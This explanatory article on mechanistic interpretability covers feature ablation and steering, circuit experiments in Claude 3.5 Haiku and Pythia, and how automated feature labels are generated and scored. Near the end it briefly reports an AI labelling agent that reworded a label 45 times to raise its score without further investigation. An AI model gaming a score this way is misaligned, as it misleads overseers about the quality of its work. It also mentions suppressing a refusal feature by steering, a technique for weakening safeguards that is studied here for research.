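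The simplest edit is ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero or to its average. Negative steering multiplies the activation by a negative number, such as −1. In a swap, researchers suppress one group of features and activate another, usually one they found on a different prompt.

Suppose $z$ is the list of feature activations, $z'$ is the edited list, and $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the features' directions. A researcher could decode $z'$ and put the result in place of the original activation $h$. But that would also delete the reconstruction error, so the output might change even if no feature had. The better edit adds only the difference:

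$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Since $h = b + Dz + e$, the result is $b + Dz' + e$, which keeps the error $e$. If the researcher changes no feature, the formula returns the original activation. Decoding alone would instead turn the activation (3, 4.5) into its one-feature reconstruction, (3.24, 4.32). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines both ablation and steering as edits that keep the error.

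Keeping the error has a drawback, which is that any part of a concept that the dictionary missed survives the ablation.

Features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are harder to edit because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature writes one unit at layer 2 and one at layer 3, but in the original model the unit at layer 2 causes the one at layer 3. If researchers add a unit at layer 2, the model already produces the unit at layer 3, and adding another there counts the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They compute the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so the edit affects later MLP outputs only after the last layer in the range. They also keep the attention patterns from the unedited run.

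### Texas, California and a planned rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas circuit, in which "Texas" and "capital" features together promote "Austin". They named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

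They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. On the original prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state. If the "California" features only promoted words related to California, "Los Angeles" would be just as natural an answer. Swaps also worked with some places that are not US states, although the researchers had to activate those features more strongly.

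In the best-known of these experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet, following a line that ends in "grab it" with one that ends in "starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the probable last word, and so did activating a "green" feature from another poem. Editing the features had this effect only at the line break, not at any other token tested. It also changed the words between the line break and the last word. The "rabbit" features promote comparisons such as "like a", and without them the model chose a different transition that could lead to "habit".

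In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. One line they present as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may carry the idea of the animal as well as the word.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half the poems studied. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words the model plans.

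Some edits also carry over between languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. This required activating the synonym features at about four times their normal strength, and the published result uses six times.

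### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used interventions to build circuits as well as to test them. Each circuit explains a behaviour across a set of prompts. To study subject–verb agreement, they paired prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured the model's preference $m$ for "are" over "is". A feature's *indirect effect* is the change in $m$ when the feature is given its activation from the other prompt and everything before it stays the same.

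Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,\left(z_i^{\text{other}} - z_i\right).$$

If a feature has an activation of 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. A more accurate version averages the gradient at ten points between the two activations. The circuit consists of the features and error nodes with the largest estimated effects.

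To score a circuit, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average and measure how much of the preference remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

Here $m(\text{nothing})$ is the preference when every node has its average value. If the preference is 3 for the whole model, 0.5 for an empty circuit and 1.75 for the circuit being tested, that circuit's faithfulness is 0.5. This score measures whether the circuit preserves the output, which is weaker than mechanistic faithfulness.

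For Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the preference on average, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Arora and colleagues later traced much of this gap to the choice of which numbers to count as neurons. Marks and colleagues describe one circuit in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause in between, and others promote the matching verb. The researchers limited this circuit to 86 nodes to keep the labelling manageable, and it explained much less of the preference, with a faithfulness of 0.21. A September 2026 review by Shi and colleagues gives this figure for the interpreted circuits in general, but Marks and colleagues state it only for this one.

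Removing a few nodes from the agreement circuits destroyed the model's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. Some of these features are therefore necessary for the behaviour, but far from sufficient. Removing the residual stream's error nodes also severely disrupted the model, so the circuits depend on parts that nobody has interpreted. Ameisen and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues, note that faithfulness scores are sensitive to small choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. The score of 0.21 might therefore be different under another procedure.

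An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely largely on gender. With their method, SHIFT, they found the features behind the classifier's decisions, had a person judge which were irrelevant to the task, and ablated those. For Pythia-70M, the person reviewed 67 features and rejected 55.

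They tested the result on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows the lowest accuracy among these four groups. The figures for Gemma 2 2B and for random ablation are those reported by Shi and colleagues.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random features ablated | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Chosen features ablated | 76.0% | 50.0% |
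| Chosen features ablated, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| New classifier built on 20 chosen keywords | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Ablating random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. The person chose them without any examples of male nurses or female professors, but knew what the task was and could recognise gender as irrelevant to it. Shi and colleagues also point out that nobody compared SHIFT with the obvious simple method of fitting one direction for gender and removing it.

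### How well graphs predict the effects of edits

Case studies come from prompts where the method worked. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each prompt's graph for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. A feature's influence over all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

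A correlation of 0.72 is useful for choosing experiments, but many individual predictions are still wrong. The comparison also ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graph correctly predicted which features promote others and which suppress them.

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer on, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a similarity of 0.8 would have an error of exactly 0.4, so the change in the replacement model was roughly the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction. In their more detailed results, the similarity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

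The errors then compound over several layers. The vector's direction drifts gradually, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation denominators causes the size errors, because the original model would rescale a growing vector and the replacement model does not.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately but did not improve the predictions, and the largest did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. A transcoder can evidently get better at copying the model's outputs without getting better at predicting how the model responds to a change. Transcoders trained separately for each layer scored about the same on direction. Shi and colleagues found no independent audit of CLTs comparable to those for sparse autoencoders.

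Predictions made without a graph can be much worse. Guo and colleagues studied the common practice of choosing features by how closely their activations track a behaviour. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a statistical score barely changed this, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and dictionaries. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from the gradient got the direction right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from a simple linear fit between feature and output. The linear fit probably did worse partly because it used only the last token, while the ablation also applied to earlier ones.

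Features that look alike can also behave differently. In a preliminary experiment from May 2026 that Shi and colleagues describe, a language model had to pick, from three to five similar CLT features, the one that would steer a prompt. A score of 0 was perfect and 0.5 was chance. The model scored 0.457 with example passages alone, 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each candidate connects to, and 0.355 with all the available information. The connections in a circuit therefore give some information about a feature's effects that its examples do not, but not enough for the model to choose reliably.

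### Strong edits, chosen layers and guaranteed agreement

To change the output, researchers often have to push features much further than ordinary text would. In the acronym circuit, reversing the sign of "say _A" had only a minor effect on "DAG", but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism, and that a stronger push makes up for the rest. This is plausible, given what the dictionary leaves in the error term. But a feature's activation is never negative in a normal run, so a model pushed into such a state may not work as it usually does.

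In other settings, strong edits do damage. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Cassano and colleagues that used autoencoder features to erase concepts from image generators. At a typical edit strength, 45 to 100 per cent of the edited activations were outside the normal size range, and 43 to 61 per cent of the images had visible flaws, compared with 1 or 2 per cent before editing. On AxBench, the steering benchmark for language models, every method made the model worse at following instructions as the steering strength increased.

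Measuring a large effect on the target reveals little about side effects. In another experiment reported by Shi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions correctly, but got only 48.1 per cent right when the questions also expressed a harmful intent. Negatively steering a single refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93 per cent. The researchers did not report what else the edit changed.

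The choice of layers also makes the results look too favorable. Constrained patching requires choosing the last layer to edit, and Ameisen and colleagues usually tried many and reported the one with the largest effect. They also edited whole groups of features and mostly checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. These experiments do not test the graph's far more detailed predictions about how strongly each feature affects each other feature.

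Constrained patching also guarantees that some predictions come true. Suppose that in a graph, feature A promotes B, B promotes C, and C promotes the output. The edge from A to B is a product of fixed numbers because the attention patterns are frozen. If the edit ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream, nothing else can intervene, so suppressing A must lower B by exactly the amount in the graph, even if the rest of the circuit is wrong. The experiment tests the graph only when the effect has to pass through the original model's own layers to reach C or the output.

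Some of the agreement behind the 0.72 correlation is probably of this kind, since those edits ended two layers after the source and many of the affected features must have been close by. In the Dallas experiment, the fall in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may also have been guaranteed, depending on the layers, but the output "Sacramento" was not. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

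### Unused routes and hidden causes

Even a change in the output can be misleading, because an edit may act through a route that the model does not normally use. In the example based on Makelov and colleagues' argument, the output is the sum of the last two of three numbers. Copying the component of A's state, (2, 0, 1), along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B's state, (0, 0, 0), changed B's state to (1, 1, 0). B then had the same output as A, although the edit had not changed the third number, which is the real cause of A's output.

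Ablation does not reveal the mistake. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) from A leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, the same as B's. The direction looks like the cause because adding it produces the behaviour and removing it stops the behaviour. But both tests gave the second number a value it has on neither input: 1 after the addition and −1 after the removal.

Testing the parts separately shows that only their mixture has an effect. Copying A's first number into B gives (2, 0, 0) and copying its second gives (0, 0, 0), and the output is 0 both times. A dictionary feature could be such a mixture, because training usually doesn't account for which parts of the activation later layers use.

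Guo and colleagues prove a related limit. If an edit moves an activation in a direction in which natural activations never vary, two models could behave identically on all natural text yet respond to the edit in opposite ways. Their experiments compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven activations can vary along at most ten independent directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Their finding that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation is therefore less alarming than it sounds.

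Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real cause because removing it doesn't change the top answer. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 4 points, and two paths each contribute 3 points to that lead. Removing only one path leaves the right answer ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 2. A researcher who ablated one path at a time and looked only at the top answer would conclude that neither path mattered.

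Parallel paths occur in language models. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from the athlete to "basketball" and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Ablating the start of either path had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other path. The paths were only partly redundant, so the ablations revealed both. Ameisen and colleagues also mention that initially inactive features could become active after an edit and partly undo it. For these reasons, they do not require every part of a circuit to be necessary for the output.

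### Transcoders that skip steps

A critique published in August 2026 questions whether such circuits explain anything, even when their features have effects. It applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 Small with five everyday prompts, including "Make America Great" and "To be or not to be, that is the", and examined the feature with the most influence just before the output for each prompt. That feature promoted the model's top answer in only two of the five cases. One was a feature for closing brackets, after "Copyright (C", and the other was a feature for "question". The features that fed into those two were unclear or seemed to concern casual exclamations.

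Five prompts are very few, and judging a circuit by one feature at its end is harsh when several features may act together. The complaint is still fair, because a list of influential features does not explain the steps between them. The critique attributes the problem to dictionaries that describe each layer separately and predicts that cross-layer transcoders will do better, citing Anthropic's circuits for addition.

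Cross-layer transcoders have a problem of their own, which a small hand-built network makes clear. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it has to detect when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad k = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $k$ with the other pair. The second layer has a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+k-1)$, which is 1 only when the two values in each pair differ. The network therefore takes two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

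Researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and the other four handled cases where a pair matched. The CLT produced the second layer's output by adding up what these features wrote there, so its circuit went from the inputs to the answer in one step. When each layer had its own transcoder, the second layer's features did read the first layer's results.

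On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both $e$ and $g$ are 1 and the answer is 1. If a researcher sets $e$ to zero in the original network, the second neuron computes 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the answer becomes 0. The CLT's circuit has no connection from $e$ to the answer, so it predicts that the answer will stay at 1.

The sparsity penalty used in training encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. Once a feature is active, writing to later layers adds little to the penalty, so training puts less pressure on the CLT to represent the steps in between.

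A language model can't memorise its inputs as easily as a network with only 16 possible inputs, which may limit the problem, but some results suggest that it still occurs. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers of a CLT made nearly all the direct contributions to the top answer, while with separate transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

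The CLT may also be mechanistically unfaithful on the Copenhagen prompt. Its shorter graph omits the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfaithful if the original model also has that exchange. The shorter path is easier to read, but the CLT could have produced it by merging true duplicates or by skipping real steps, so path length alone can't show whether the CLT is faithful.

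The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a model's behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The graph from separate transcoders includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which are active on many kinds of text, and suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised detail. The cross-layer transcoder's graph has no such features and suggests pure memorisation. Steering the verb features negatively made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The model therefore responds to those features, but it may not have relied on them to complete the real licence, so the cross-layer transcoder's explanation could still be right.

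## How labels are written and scored

Features come out of training numbered but unnamed. A researcher can study a handful and write a phrase for each, but labeling a dictionary of millions requires a language model to write the labels and an automatic way to check them. The usual procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but the vast majority scored poorly.

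### From passages to a phrase

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders, whose features scored much better than neurons. The method first records where each feature is active in 10 million tokens of text. A language model then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description of what the passages have in common. One feature was active on words and phrases such as "return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

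The choice of passages affects the label. Using only the passages with the strongest activations produces short, specific labels that often fail on weaker activations, which are far more common. Using passages from the whole range produces labels that cover more cases but can become too broad to be informative. Short passages also hide any pattern that a feature tracks over a longer stretch of text. Some features have no passages to label. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent were never active in the sample.

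Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than labels from Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, and both sets scored about as well as labels written by a person.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A label made from passages describes what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might help the model count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either case.

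*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. A label based on only one of these patterns would mislead, but both together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues label effects in two ways. The cheaper one, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction $d_i$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

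$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i).$$

The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. For both methods, a language model turns the list of tokens into a phrase.

The researchers then tested both kinds of label on thousands of features and neurons. They tested whether a label described the trigger by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This test is lenient, since one strongly activating sentence can be enough for a label to pass. They tested whether a label described the effect by generating text while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, and guessing would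 succeed a third of the time.

Labels made from passages usually did better on the first test, and labels made from tokens usually did better on the second, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best, and for Gemma 2 it improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent on both tests.

The researchers also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the effect was a more general version of the trigger, and for the other 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses an AI agent to label a feature's trigger, its effect and the link between them. It found that the trigger and effect were not equivalent for most of the features whose trigger and effect the agent could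 both label reliably.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* estimates a feature's likely triggers from the encoder vector and the model's input-token vectors, and its likely effects from the decoder direction and $W_U$, without using passages or a labelling model. A feature counts as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens resemble one another in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. By this standard, the effects of about 24 per cent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B are semantic. These percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers set at the median of one layer, so they are not an absolute count of meaningful features.

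A language model's judgements of the same token lists mostly matched the classification, with a kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, ablating a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating a comparable non-semantic feature did. This is partly expected, because the top token is by definition the one that the feature's direction favours most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with semantic effects rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last, while features in early layers were more often tied to particular input tokens. Features that fail the test may still be meaningful, since they may represent something that no list of tokens can express or mainly affect where attention goes.

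### How researchers score a label

Most scores measure how well a second language model can predict a feature's activations from the label. Bills and colleagues used *simulation*, in which the model predicts the activation on every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose a feature's activations on the five words "She will never return home" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. If the model predicts 10 on "return" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.97. If it predicts 10 on "home" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0, even though the model correctly predicted that the feature is active in this sentence.

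Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper scores. The table lists each score's cost for 100 passages per feature and its rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
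| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Rank passages by their similarity to the label | $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Predict the text of a passage better with the label than with a dummy label | – | 0.34 |

Detection would count both predictions for "She will never return home" as correct, because it doesn't test which token is active. But a label that names the right word but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

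None of these scores tests a label of a feature's effect. For that, Paulo and colleagues use an *intervention score*. They generate text with and without the feature amplified and measure how much more likely the label seems to a language model after it reads the edited text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})].$$

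If the edit raises the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the score is about 2.3. Scores are comparable between features only when the edits are equally strong, because a strong enough edit can make the output repetitive and so easy to describe. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One such feature promotes words about reputation but has no simple trigger. A low score for a trigger label can therefore mean the feature is easier to describe by its effect.

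### What a score of 90 per cent means

Suppose a scoring model uses a label to sort 50 passages that activate a feature and 50 that do not. It accepts 45 of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 5 of the others, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. Half the passages in this test activate the feature, but in ordinary text, according to Paulo and colleagues, fewer than 1 in 10,000 do.

If the feature activates on 1 in 10,000 passages, a million passages include 100 that activate it, and the label matches 90 of them. The label also matches a tenth of the other 999,900, which makes about 1,100 false matches for each correct one. For half of the matches to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.009 per cent. A test with 50 or even 100 non-activating passages is too small to measure a rate that low.

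Random non-activating passages are also easy to reject, even with a vague label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore tests labels on non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) required a neuron to be active on all the texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 neurons had high error rates by this standard.

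*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a score also depends on the quality of both the label and the feature. A low score might mean that the label is poor or that the feature has no clear meaning. A high score doesn't show that training found anything, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as trained ones.

### Text that should activate a feature but doesn't

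The passages used to write a label all activate the feature, so they cannot show where it fails to activate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its known examples. For each feature, a language model is given 15 examples and generates ten similar texts, and the score is the share of these new texts that activate the feature. The instructions don't include a label, so a bad label cannot lower the score. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

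Tian and colleagues applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate the feature.

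The 82 features are only 6 per cent of those with good labels, but the true share could be higher. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, excluding those that were too rare or that often became inactive when their examples were shortened. This filtering probably favours simple features. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, as when a "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

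In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this decline in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, using paraphrases instead of new texts. For rarer features, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when the number of features kept per token rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary size made little difference. The extra features are weak ones near the cutoff, where a small change in wording can replace one with another. Adding a training objective that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors raised the sensitivity of rarer features by 8.8 percentage points.

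These results make it harder to choose the number of active features, because Peng and colleagues found that allowing more of them reduced feature splitting. The results also need careful interpretation, since a paraphrase can remove what a feature detects. For example, a feature for the word "sofa" should be inactive on "couch". Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend matching the test to the claim, so that a grammatical feature is expected to stay active when the words change but a feature for a particular word is not.

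### Scoring without the label

A scoring test is only useful if it is hard to pass without the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) searched several public sets of scoring data for cues that would make the tests easy to pass without it. The data included 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia.

In activating passages, the software behind those fuzzing tests marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the strongest activation. In non-activating passages, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens, of any strength, in an activating passage. Non-activating passages therefore have more marked tokens, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating passages.

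A rule that only counted the marks had a balanced accuracy of 96.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for language models given the labels. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to activating and non-activating passages. The rule was given in advance the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A version without this information still scored higher than the language models on 500 further features, at 90.2 per cent compared with 84.4 per cent.

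OpenAI's 2023 data contain a different cue, because the files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, which used the labels, reached 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used the cue because it did not see the order of the passages, but the comparison shows how little the labels helped it predict activations.

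The fuzzing scorers may not have used their cue either. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. On newly selected passages without the position cue, Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, had a correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given labels shuffled between features. The labels therefore contain information about when features are active.

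Chen found no evidence that the cues had changed published rankings of features or dictionaries. This is only weak evidence that the rankings were unaffected, because in all 200 trials the same test also missed a cue that Chen had planted. The risk is clearer for models trained to score labels. A small model trained on passages without labels reached 83 per cent of the score of the same model trained with labels.

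### Attempts to write better labels

One way to improve a label is to look for cases that contradict it. In 2023, Bills and colleagues raised their labels' scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neurons' activations on them, and revising the labels based on the results. Ma and colleagues improved labels both by developing several revisions of each one in a branching search and by dividing labels into components so that one label can cover several meanings.

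Counterexamples can also lead researchers to reject a label entirely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested features that seemed to represent reasoning and concluded that they can instead track simpler properties that often accompany reasoning.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole cycle with AI agents. One agent proposes four labels from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, and others write test sentences, measure the activations, and accept, reject or revise each label. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't".

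Han and colleagues compared the agents' labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. They measured how often new sentences written from a label activated the feature, and how well the label predicted activations on existing text. Averaged over the 12 layers they tested, the first measure rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with the agents', and the second rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on the task the agents practise while revising, when they repeatedly write sentences to activate the feature. Still, it is useful for a label to help people find activating text, and Neuronpedia's labels often failed to do so.

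Another agent did no better than the standard method. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked 50 automatic labels for Gemma 2 2B by hand and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test sentences and amplify features. On 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6 per cent on detection, fuzzing and embedding, compared with 83.8 per cent for the standard method and 67.6 per cent for labels written by human experts.

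The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Parkhamchuk and Payne measured only how well labels predict activations on existing passages, and Han and colleagues also found small gains on that measure. The studies also used different models for their agents, and 27 features are too few to establish a real difference between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent.

The low scores of the human labels are more surprising. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were better, and that the scoring model gave them lower scores because they were more detailed. For one feature, the standard label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent on detection, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent. For another feature, an expert's label, that it anticipates a word related to applications, scored 55 per cent, while a description of the input scored 85.5 per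 cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria for the experts' labels, so their judgement that these labels were better is not independent. But the low score in the second example is consistent with the design of detection, which gives no credit for describing a feature's effect.

An agent that tries to raise such scores can end up rewording a label instead of investigating the feature further. In one run, the agent tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased the label 45 times to gain 2 per cent, without running another experiment.

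## What a label leaves out

A label is easiest to check on a task small enough for researchers to try every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues did this with addition, giving Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, or 10,000 problems in all. They then plotted when each feature was active on the equals sign, using a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each plot shows exactly when the feature is active within this task. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

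### How the model adds 36 and 59

In the circuit for 36+59, one path computes the last digit of the answer and others compute its approximate size. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" promote a "6 plus 9" feature, which promotes features for sums ending in 5. On the other paths, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to features for sums near 92. The last features in the circuit combine the two results to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

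To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group of features in turn. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the magnitude features mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the size on separate paths, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at a particular wrong digit.

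There is a mathematical reason why the circuit needs a "6 plus 9" feature. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly receives one contribution from each, so its total input has the form $u(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$. It follows that

$$u(1,4) + u(2,3) = u(1,3) + u(2,4).$$

If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5. So no single step can produce a feature for "the sum is 5". The circuit first needs features that detect particular pairs, which later features can group by their sum.

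### Wrong names in arithmetic and elsewhere

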